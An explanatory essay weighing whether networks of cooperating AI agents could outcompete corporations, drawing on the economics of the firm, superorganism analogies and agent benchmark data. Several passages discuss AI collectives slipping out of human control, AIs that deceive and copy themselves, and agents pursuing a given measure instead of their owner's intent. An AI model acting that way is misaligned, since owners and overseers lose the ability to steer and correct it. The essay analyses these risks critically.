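# Could large groups of cooperating AI agents outcompete corporations? The economic argument and the superorganism analogy

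## What the claim says, and what would count as outcompeting a corporation

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a large, growing network of cooperating AI agents could outcompete big corporations in their own markets. The economic part of the argument is that agents are software, so an owner can copy them in minutes, run them day and night and perhaps coordinate them more cheaply than people. The other part is an analogy that compares the network to single cells that joined into bodies, to an ant colony that functions as one organism, or to a humanity so closely linked that it forms a "world mind".

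In a company of a few thousand people that sells accounting software, programmers write and test the product, support staff answer customers, lawyers read contracts, a finance office pays the bills, and layers of managers keep everyone on the same plan. If software did each of these jobs, one program could split the year's plan into projects and assign them to a hundred others, which would split them again, until several thousand programs were writing code, answering complaints and checking one another's work at all hours. Customers might notice little, but a computing bill would replace most of the payroll.

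A small part of this already exists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that one of its engineers gave its model Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays the company's account that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The result boots on a laptop and has drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, a login screen and an installer. If a thousand agents had run without a break, they would have worked 192,000 hours, roughly what a hundred people work in a year. But the account comes from the company that sells the model, and a prototype doesn't have to keep customers as a corporation does.

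An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Copies are agents that run the same trained model, each with its own instructions and working memory, so two copies can do different jobs without knowing about each other. An agent collective is a group of agents that share information or divide work, regardless of who owns them. A firm is an organisation that directs work by giving instructions instead of buying each piece on a market, and a corporation is the usual legal form of a large firm. Coordination cost is the time, effort and other resources that people or agents use up in getting many workers to act on one plan, including through meetings, reports, misread instructions, duplicated work and waiting. Economists have long treated it as one reason why firms stop growing.

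### Three versions of the claim

The claim comes in three versions, which are easy to run together:

- Version A: a company that people own but agents staff beats companies that people staff.
- Version B: a network of agents with no company around it beats companies.
- Version C: the collective becomes one mind, which outgrows all companies.

Version A changes who does the work but keeps the company, including its shareholders, bank account, legal capacity to sign contracts and be sued, and a leader who can stop a project. Version B removes the company and needs a substitute for each of these. Version C is more demanding still, because the agents would have to keep pursuing one aim as their number grew, without coordination overhead cancelling out what each new agent adds.

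Some of the most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies and concerns version A. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sent four researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its internal index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and found human researchers still in control. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending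 and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it describes a firm with owners, managers and a very large computing budget that got faster when its staff used agents. That is no reason to think the agents would have made the same progress without the firm, which chose the goals and paid for the chips. The operating system is limited as evidence in the same way, because an employee set the task and the employer paid for it.

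Easy coordination may even work against version B, because if agents are easy to manage, a company can manage more of them, which leaves less room for independent networks. Agents' failure inside companies would be stronger evidence against version B than their success would be for it, since agents too unreliable to do a company's work under human supervision would be unlikely to do better with nobody in charge.

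### What "outcompete" could mean

The simplest meaning of outcompeting a corporation is doing the same work at lower cost, and even that depends on the size of the job. METR has proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an agent and spending on a human produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each per run, and their expenditure horizons came out between $0 and $3,300. An agent was a better buy than a human only at budgets below its horizon. METR calls its figure for human cost very uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models.

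Lower costs don't necessarily make a firm grow faster. When every firm can rent the same agents, competitors cut their prices and the savings go to customers. For example, IBTimes UK reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 at token prices 20% below its predecessor's. The article also reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. Any business with an account can get the same prices, including a firm's competitors.

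Growth and market share are also different measures. A collective that doubles its revenue every year from a tiny base stays small for a long time, and one that takes nearly the whole market for translating product manuals doesn't affect most big corporations. Control of resources (chips, electricity, land and money) is the sense of outcompeting that matters most for the more dramatic predictions. It's also the furthest from ordinary competition, because a collective could in principle gain resources by theft or persuasion without selling anything.

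The choice of rival matters as much as the choice of measure. Versions B and C have to beat the company in version A, because firms can adopt the same agents and some are doing so fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month; at the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When OpenAI asked its research staff what they would trade to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. An agent collective may look formidable against a firm that still works as it did in 2022, but beating a company that refuses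 agents would show only that companies should use them.

People discuss this as a catastrophic risk because companies currently depend on employees, who can refuse an order, leak it, strike or quit. An owner with an obedient staff of agents would escape most of those checks, so version A could concentrate great power in a few hands. In versions B and C, even the owner may no longer be involved. Agents would buy from agents, invest the proceeds and decide what to build next, and people who neither earned wages nor made those decisions would have few ways to steer the economy. People disagree strongly about how close any such danger is. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who spoke for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very many people or someone or something overthrows the government. The magazine calls that timeline an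 outlier even among those who fear such outcomes. These warnings also concern runaway AI progress in general, so they don't specifically support the claim about corporations.

### Corporations as an earlier superhuman intelligence

Organisations already do things that no individual could. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to explain in what sense that makes them superhuman. Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, collective superintelligence comes from combining many minds, and quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing human group. Corporations excel at work that managers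 can divide into many parts, each small enough for one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once.

Adding staff does little for the other two qualities. No number of programmers can write an operating system in one minute, and AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

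Small-group experiments fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several. In 1932, Shaw gave spatial, logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved many more of them. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had objected. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions. Groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. All of these groups were much smaller than a corporation.

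A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article goes further and denies that corporations are superintelligent. The reader argues that share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or corrects a mistake that many outsiders had recognised for years, so an observer can't assume that a corporation has found the best move available. A reply to the comment says that this kind of efficiency is relative. That seems right for competition, since an agent collective would only need to make fewer or less costly obvious mistakes than the firms it faces.

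Agents could loosen the limit on speed, since they work without rest and their owner can start more of them at once. Improving quality by adding agents is harder. Averaging many people's guesses improves accuracy because random errors cancel out, but copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. A thousand copies of a mediocre physicist, like ten thousand different mediocre physicists, would probably not match the work of an excellent one.

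### What one agent can do in November 2026

How much a collective can achieve through numbers depends on what each member can do alone. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

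METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

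Several things limit what the number shows. At METR's usual threshold, an agent with a horizon of one week fails half the tasks of that length. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had the same weakness, since its staff had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The statistical uncertainty can also be very large. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

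The tasks are also tidier than most work, with answers that a computer can check. METR's update therefore added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

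Task lengths are much shorter in records of real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, an author and investor who thinks the popular forecasts are far too fast, estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap arises, as Naam acknowledges, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

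Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Mollick is more positive in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), calling Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he adds that computer work is only one part of most jobs.

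For a company, consistency may matter more than the longest task an agent has finished. In ShellBench, a test of everyday chores amid emails, calendars and phishing attempts, researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three runs, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. About a tenth of the attempts that got the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. Such failures compound when one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If five steps in a row each succeed 80% of the time and nobody checks the work in between, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

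## 1911 to 2026: from the ant colony to the world mind

Errors pile up when one AI agent works from another's output, yet ant colonies work steadily even though each ant can achieve little alone. In parts of the Alps, ants extend their nests towards the south or east so regularly that mountaineers lost in fog have used the nests as a compass. The American zoologist William Morton Wheeler took facts like this as evidence that a colony is an organism, in a lecture published in 1911 as *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*. Later writers extended the comparison to all of humanity, and then to humanity together with its machines.

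### The colony as an organism

Wheeler meant the claim literally. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed mainly at feeding itself, reproducing, and protecting itself and its offspring. The definition doesn't require the parts to touch, so a colony can meet it just as an animal can.

His evidence came from how colonies grow, breed and recover. The queen and the young winged males and females handle reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do in an animal, while the sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of the body. Each species has a typical colony size, and in some species colonies never exceed fifty or a hundred ants, however much food they have. A large colony can bud, which means that young queens each leave with a band of workers and start nests nearby. Colonies also repair themselves. A young queen who loses all her workers will raise another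 brood if she has enough stored fat. When a colony loses its queen, a worker often begins to lay eggs, although she can't produce new workers or queens.

Wheeler's examples also show how outsiders can exploit a colony. The queens of some parasitic species enter the nest of another species, whose own queen soon dies, and the resident workers raise the intruder's eggs. Blood-red slave-maker ants raise beetle larvae that eat the ants' own brood. The ants then seem to try to replace the lost workers by turning queen larvae into workers, but they start too late and produce half-formed ants that are useless as either. Wheeler offered this as a case of self-repair, but the colony also loses future queens because its workers feed a parasite.

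Wheeler included human society in his list of true organisms but left out the Earth and the universe, which the German philosopher Gustav Fechner had called organisms. He left them out because treating the cosmos as an organism required too many assumptions from outside biology.

### How ants coordinate without a leader

Nobody runs an ant colony, not even the queen, who lays eggs but gives no orders. Wheeler quoted Solomon's remark that ants have "neither guide, overseer nor ruler". The poet Maurice Maeterlinck credited the order in a beehive to a "spirit of the hive", and the biologist Hans Driesch proposed that something non-physical controls living things. Wheeler thought Driesch's idea was useless to a working biologist, but he had no mechanism to replace it.

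Social insects coordinate largely through stigmergy, a term the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 for his work on termites. One animal changes its surroundings and others respond to the change, so they coordinate without meeting. The ant trail is the simplest case, and a small model with invented numbers illustrates it.

Suppose two paths connect a nest to some food. An ant walks the short path in one minute and the long path in two, and each crossing leaves one unit of scent. The first 100 ants have no scent to follow, so 50 take each path. After one minute, the ants on the short path reach the food. The only scent at that end is their own, so they walk home the way they came. They reach the nest at minute two, just as the other 50 ants reach the food. The short path now has 100 units of scent and the long path has 50.

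Which path the next ants choose depends on how strongly they prefer the stronger scent. If the chance of choosing a path is proportional to the square of its scent, each ant takes the short path with probability 100²/(100² + 50²), or 80%. The ants that take it add more scent, which increases its lead over the long path.

Evaporation clears trails that ants no longer use. If a fraction *e* of the scent evaporates and ants deposit *d* units each minute, a path with *S* units will have (1 − *e*)*S* + *d* units a minute later. The amount settles at *d*/*e*, where losses equal deposits. When a tenth evaporates each minute, 20 crossings a minute, at one unit each, keep a path at 200 units. An abandoned path loses about two-thirds of its scent in ten minutes.

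Each ant in this model responds only to the scent in front of it and never compares the paths. It needs no more information in a colony of a million than in a colony of a hundred, so the ants can coordinate with very little information by the standards of a company.

But the same feedback can keep ants on a bad route. If a shortcut opens after the long path has built up 200 units of scent, and a few stray ants leave 10 units on it, only about one ant in 400 will take the shortcut. Evaporation doesn't help while traffic keeps renewing the old trail. Stigmergy also works only for problems that a simple mark can capture. Scent can lead ants to food, but two parties negotiating a contract need a richer signal.

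### From the colony to the planet

In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed building a brain for humanity. At the centenary of London University he watched delegates from all over the world file past, and reflected that all this learning had less influence on events than one stubborn newspaper owner. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia as the remedy. Its staff would collect, sort, summarise and compare knowledge from every university and research institute, and constantly revise a standard set of twenty to forty volumes. The organisation could be a network spread over many places, with some of its contents duplicated.

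The Marginalian (2022) quotes Wells telling an audience that "a sort of cerebrum for humanity" was already beginning to form. Most of what he wrote, though, was a plan for an institution with editors and a directorate, whose aims would come from the people who built it. He wanted "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself" that could guide public affairs, and he warned against letting it become a dictatorship of knowledge.

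The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), thought that evolution was already producing such a thing, so nobody needed to build it. His "noosphere" is a layer of thought around the Earth, made up of human minds and everything that connects them. He argued that earlier species had always branched apart, but humans draw together because they can reflect on their own thoughts, and so communicate and combine. They also inherit much of what they need through schools, books and customs instead of genes. In his view, their machines were so interdependent that they tended to form one worldwide mechanism, and radio, television and the early computers were linking human brains into a "Brain of brains".

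Teilhard saw unemployment as part of this scheme. Machines were putting tens of millions of people out of work, and he thought this would free their minds for research, which he expected to become humanity's main occupation.

He noted that each person in this brain thinks, unlike the nerve cells in an ordinary one. He conceded that "no distinct center of superhuman consciousness has yet appeared on earth", but he expected humanity to become centred on itself eventually, perhaps after several million years, and called the process irresistible. He thought the two great power blocs of his day would inevitably merge sooner than that. His main argument was that the trend had run one way for a long time, which is weak evidence that it can't stop or split.

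### Description, prediction and purpose

By this point writers were comparing societies to organisms for different purposes. Some used the comparison to describe how a society works, some to predict that its parts would become more tightly connected, and some to claim that the society as a whole has aims that its members don't. These claims need different evidence, and even if the description is good, the other two may still be false.

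Like Wheeler's lecture, much of *The Global Superorganism* (2007) is descriptive. In it, Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, asks how useful it is to model society as if it were an organism. He starts from autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, as a cell makes the molecules that keep it running. Society renews itself in this way because people raise other people and make machines, and the machines help to make more machines. Heylighen then looks for society's equivalents of a metabolism, a nervous system and an immune system, and he counts the police, the courts and the army as the immune system.

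Heylighen holds that only global society meets his definition of an organism. A corporation doesn't, because it depends on organised things from outside, such as trained people and finished goods. By the same test, a network of AI agents that buys its chips and electricity wouldn't qualify either.

Heylighen also predicts a tighter division of labour, fewer hierarchies and a computer network that learns and makes decisions, which he calls the global brain. But in a passage that the writer David Ronfeldt quotes in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Heylighen concedes that one could probably predict most of these developments from a weaker theory of globalisation. He values the organism model because it allows a more detailed analysis of specialised functions. If he is right, the analogy helps identify what to look for, but most of the predictions come from ordinary economics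 and technology.

Other writers made more confident predictions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002), in *World Wide Brain*, argued that the internet was developing into a "global Web mind", a distributed intelligence that would surpass human abilities, and treated the change as inevitable. Clément Vidal (2024), in *What is the noosphere?*, classified the noosphere as both a planetary superorganism and a major evolutionary transition, a step after which units that once reproduced alone can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

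An older prediction comes closest to the claim about corporations because it is also about competition. Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin (1993) wrote that "it is the integrated part of humanity that will ultimately control the Universe", meaning that people who join the larger whole will prevail over those who stay out. They thought this because only integrated and immortal beings, in their view, could reach the stars. That is no reason to expect a more integrated group to win customers from a less integrated one.

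Gregory Stock made the strongest claims about the collective itself. In *Metaman* (1993), he called humanity and its creations "truly a living entity" and, like Wheeler, meant it literally. He saw Metaman's brain in the networks of science, government and business, which sense conditions, interpret them and respond. He thought it might one day become conscious, and wrote that it "discovers its own global necessities and acts upon them".

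That last claim goes beyond his evidence. Stock also wrote that Metaman's behaviour is the totality of individual actions. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whose review *Mankind Unified, Transcended* largely agrees with the book, describes Metaman as acting through individual market, political and technical decisions. The wishes of voters, engineers and water companies explain why a city builds a reservoir. To show that Metaman had an aim of its own, Stock would have needed an example of behaviour that its members' aims couldn't explain.

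The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, makes a more careful argument for something similar, and AI has a central place in it. Her premises are that:

- AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which for her includes savant systems that far exceed people in some respects and fail badly in others;
- one or more of these systems gains an integrated presence across the internet, together with leading apps and search engines;
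- people become nodes that both send information to the system and receive it, through brain implants, wearable computers or just phones;
- people connected in this way are parts of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She finds the second hard to check, because such a system could have hidden capacities, but expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue. She says these networks would "evolve goals". She also worries that AI services from separate companies could organise themselves into a larger system that nobody understands or controls.

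The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If owning a phone is enough to make someone part of a global brain, then being part of one is little evidence that its members work towards a common end. The one-mind version of the claim about corporations requires a shared aim, and neither a description of society as an organism nor a forecast of closer links would show that one exists.

### Robert Wright's *The God Test* and its reviewers

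In *The God Test*, published in June 2026, the journalist Robert Wright adds AIs to Teilhard's noosphere, a planetary brain whose nodes were people. Wright wants readers to take seriously a global brain whose "neurons increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs", according to Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*. He calls each language model a brain of brains because it has absorbed a condensed version of what very many people know, and he calls the noosphere that contains these models a "brain of brains of brains".

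This is mainly a prediction, but Wright also warns about AIs that understand power and deception, copy themselves and collaborate with other AIs, especially when careless people deploy them. He wants humanity to respond by forming a true global community, helped by meditation and a better understanding of other people's points of view. He says he thinks about the worldwide brain in strictly material terms, but he is "emphatically open" to the idea that the laws of nature serve some larger purpose.

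Reviewers disagree about that purpose. In Undark, Anil Ananthaswamy praises Wright's grasp of the big picture but considers the claim that evolution may have a purpose possibly the most contentious in the book. He also sees a tension in asking the same AI models that threaten to destabilise the world to help people understand each other. The New Republic's reviewer calls Wright's account of evolution "mostly hokum", arguing that bacteria, worms and crabs survive, many simple creatures evolved recently, and many complex ones died out. The reviewer adds that an ant colony does remarkably clever things without being conscious, so clever behaviour by a network of AIs wouldn't show that a mind had emerged.

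Stock wrote that evolution broadly moves towards ever greater complexity. Even if he is right that the most complex living things have become more complex over time, they have not displaced the simple ones. By the same reasoning, larger and more integrated organisations would not necessarily displace smaller ones.

Reviewers are more receptive to Wright's practical argument. The New Republic's reviewer shares his wish for stronger international institutions but doubts that fear of AI will produce them, because eighty years of nuclear weapons haven't made countries more cooperative. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* accepts his point that companies competing for users train AIs to have traits users like, which need not include honesty. The reviewer also endorses his call for a global community but finds the book's advice underwhelming beside its cosmic claims, with too little about AI policy.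 Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* says Teilhard was premature in prophesying that communications would end national enmities, and calls for scepticism and democratic control.

### Objections to a planetary organism

Natural selection can produce well-coordinated groups only if there are many of them. Ant colonies compete for food and territory, and those that coordinate badly leave fewer daughter colonies. Human society as a whole has no rivals for selection to act on. The evolutionary theorist John Stewart, whom Ronfeldt quotes, agrees, writing that "There can only be one global organization at a time". He concludes that a global superorganism won't arise by the process that formed earlier ones, so people would have to create it deliberately.

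Stock's defence is that selection can work inside the whole. In Moravec's summary, people invent new devices and methods, markets sort them, and the successful ones spread through all of Metaman. That could explain why tools improve rapidly, but not why the parts should serve the whole, because whatever spreads best inside a system may harm it, as cancer harms a body. Stock also argued that people can now design and model a change before they build it, which makes trial and error less necessary. But the designers would still need to agree on what the whole was for. Moravec saw a danger in having all the "eggs in one basket", and said he would trust Metaman more if there were several of them around the solar system or nearby stars.

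Ronfeldt disputes the premise that a global superorganism would have no rivals. Heylighen thought separate, competing superorganisms were possible but unlikely, partly because global communication would make people's preferences more alike and partly because basic values are effectively universal. Writing in 2025, Ronfeldt answers that communication has made preferences less alike and that disagreements over values have grown, particularly as China has become more powerful. He expects rival superorganisms to last far into the future. If he is right, selection could act on them, but a single world mind would not form.

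The lack of rivals is an argument against a planet-wide mind, but not against smaller groups. A collective of AI agents that sold translation or software would face thousands of competitors and could lose customers to them. Whether such competition would bind agents together, as it bound cells and ants, depends on whether AI meets the conditions that biologists have worked out since 1964.

Critics also object that human society as a whole has no offspring. Heylighen replies that life depends on self-production, not reproduction, and that nobody would call a childless aunt dead. He adds that societies can reproduce in principle. Britain's colonies in North America and Australia inherited its language and customs before becoming independent, and a global society might one day found colonies on other planets. But the aunt has working organs because a very long line of her ancestors did reproduce,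 and the first planetary society would have no such ancestors. Heylighen's reply therefore supports the idea that society could count as living, but it gives no reason to expect society to be as well coordinated as an animal.

Conflict among a society's members is a harder objection to answer. Heylighen admits that humans, unlike social insects, are genetically ambivalent about the groups they belong to, and that selfish people and groups still compete. He therefore compares society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can also survive on their own. He expects conflict to decline as integration brings more cooperation. Ronfeldt objects that superorganism theorists jump from limited cooperation today to massive cooperation in the distant future and play down the struggles in between.

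Some critics fear the opposite, a superorganism so united that it oppresses its members, and they point to dictators who used organic theories of society to justify brutal rule. Heylighen answers that those theories used an outdated picture of organisms. Real organisms rely on decentralised processes, so he expects a global superorganism to bring more freedom and diversity. Ronfeldt thinks this is a good reply but still rejects the superorganism model. The freedom Heylighen expects would also make it harder for the whole to act as a single competitor, because freer parts have more chances to pursue their own aims.

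## 1937 onwards: why firms exist and what stops them growing

Every company has to get people with their own aims to act on one plan. Its staff know things that their managers don't, and they sometimes misunderstand instructions. Since 1937 economists have tried to explain why companies exist despite these problems, and why no company has absorbed all the others. A large collective of AI agents would face the same problems in some form.

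### Buying work or directing it

Economists usually say that prices coordinate a market economy. When wages rise in one trade, workers move into it without anyone telling them to. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that this isn't how a company works inside, where a workman changes departments because his employer orders him to. The economist D. H. Robertson, whom Coase quoted, called firms "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation". Firms would be unnecessary if prices could coordinate everything without effort or expense.

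Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out who sells what and at what price, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. A software company that bought every piece of programming separately would sign thousands of contracts a year. If it hires a programmer instead, the two sign one contract, under which the programmer agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. The company can also decide later what the programmer should work on, which helps because it can't list next year's bugs in advance.

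Some industries managed with less direction, such as the Lancashire cotton trade, where Coase noted that weavers could rent power and a workroom and get looms and yarn on credit. An AI agent that rented computing power by the hour and sold its work job by job would be in much the same position.

Directing people inside a firm can save money, but Coase thought that the cost of organising work there eventually rises, which is why one giant firm doesn't do everything. As managers organise more work, of more kinds and in more places, they more often put people and machines to the wrong use. Some people also want higher pay to work for a big firm, because they prefer small ones. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

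Suppose each job a company buys costs $300 in searching, bargaining and checking, on top of the price of the work. Organising the first job in-house costs $10, and each further job costs $10 more than the one before. The company does 30 jobs itself and buys the rest, because organising a thirty-first would cost $310.

AI could lower both costs. In a footnote on the telephone, Coase remarked that most inventions do this, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of organising. In the example, the number of jobs inside is the market cost divided by the amount by which each further job raises the inside cost:

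| | Market cost per job | Rise in inside cost with each job | Jobs done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300 | $10 | 30 |
| AI mainly helps buyers deal with sellers | $100 | $10 | 10 |
| AI mainly helps managers | $200 | $2 | 100 |
| AI halves both costs | $150 | $5 | 30 |

AI agents could plausibly lower either the cost of dealing on the market, by comparing suppliers and drafting contracts, or the cost of managing, by reading every internal report and assigning the next day's tasks. People who expect AI to produce giant companies often mention only the lower cost of managing, while people who expect markets to replace companies often mention only the lower cost of dealing. A network of agents outside any company could win only if the cost of dealing on the market fell much further than the cost of managing. Even then, companies would shrink but still exist, as in the second row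 of the table.

The rule's weakness is that it can fit any outcome, because anyone can claim that the two costs are equal at whatever size a firm happens to be. The economist Oliver Williamson, who built much of his own work on Coase's, wrote in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988) that this line of thought began as a tautology. Predicting whether AI will make firms larger requires estimating both costs beforehand.

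### Different aims and scattered knowledge

Part of the cost of organising people comes from the principal-agent problem. Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and whoever does it the agent. An agent in this sense can be a person, a company or a program. The principal loses out when the agent has different aims or knows more than the principal does.

For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on annual revenue may offer steep discounts every December, even if the company loses money on those sales. The owners see the revenue but not how hard she bargained. They can audit her deals, which costs money, or tie her pay to the company's profit, which also punishes her for recessions and her colleagues' mistakes. The problem recurs at each layer of management, because managers who supervise others also need supervision.

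Buying the work from outside doesn't solve this, since a contractor can cut corners too. The principal-agent problem raises both the cost of using the market and the cost of organizing work inside the firm, and which work a company keeps in-house depends partly on where the problem is worse. An AI agent doesn't want a bonus, but it can still pursue the measure it was given instead of what its owner intended.

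Even with loyal staff, managers would lack some of the knowledge they need. Hayek (1945) made this point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* against economists who wanted a central authority to plan the whole economy. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a warehouse knows of a surplus that could cover an interruption in supplies. Such facts change daily. Officials who compile them into statistics have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

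That person also needs some information about the rest of the world, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economise on it, although hardly any of them know what happened. Each user responds to one local signal, like an ant following a scent trail. A price can carry more information than a scent, because it reflects how much tin is worth in all its other uses.

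Hayek thought that even a single mind that knew all the facts would need something like prices. Without a number for the value of each resource, it would have to redo the whole plan after every small change. If he was right, a collective of agents under one owner would also need such numbers, for example to decide which agent gets scarce computing time.

Companies are much smaller than economies, so Hayek's argument doesn't rule out planning inside them, but it helps explain why planning gets harder as a company adds locations and products. Copying an AI model doesn't by itself solve this problem, because a copy that has spent a month with a customer has information that the others lack until it passes it on.

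### What a long chain of command loses

Information also degrades as it passes through a company. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that these losses limit how large a firm can usefully become. As one illustration, he cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person copied the previous person's drawing. The original drawing was an owl, but the eighteenth copy was recognisably a cat.

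In a company, reports get distorted as they pass up through the layers of management, and so do instructions as they pass down. Williamson called this "control loss". He thought it would occur even if every employee wanted exactly what the boss wanted, and that it would be worse if they didn't.

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates his model, which has three quantities. The span of control *s* is the number of people each manager supervises, *n* is the number of layers including the top one, and *a* is the fraction of a manager's intentions that the layer below carries out. The bottom layer has *s*^(*n*−1) workers, and a fraction *a*^(*n*−1) of the top manager's intentions reaches them, so their effective labour is (*as*)^(*n*−1).

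With a span of 10 and six layers, the company has 10⁵, or 100,000, workers at the bottom. If 90% of the top manager's intent survives each step down, they do as much of what the manager wants as 9⁵, or about 59,000, perfectly directed workers would. If 99% survives, the figure rises to 9.9⁵, or about 95,100, for the same 100,000 wages.

Adding a layer still increases effective labour in both cases, but wages increase faster, so growth eventually stops being profitable. Suppose a perfectly directed worker earns the company $150,000 a year after other expenses and receives $100,000 in wages, ignoring managers' pay. At 90%, the company makes the most profit with four layers and 1,000 workers at the bottom. A fifth layer would give it 10,000 workers with the output of 6,561 perfectly directed ones, and it would lose about $16 million a year. At 99%, profit would still be rising at ten billion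 workers, more than the world's population.

So a modest improvement in how faithfully each layer carries out its instructions can remove control loss as a practical limit on a company's size. Something else would then stop its growth, most obviously a shortage of customers, which the example leaves out by assuming that prices don't fall however much the company sells.

A company can also preserve more of the original intent by having fewer layers. If each manager could supervise about 316 people, three layers would be enough for 100,000 workers. If 90% of the intent survived each step (*a* = 0.9), 81% would survive both steps. Human managers can't give 316 people much attention, so *a* would probably fall. An AI manager might be able to, in which case flattening the hierarchy would help as much as improving the messages.

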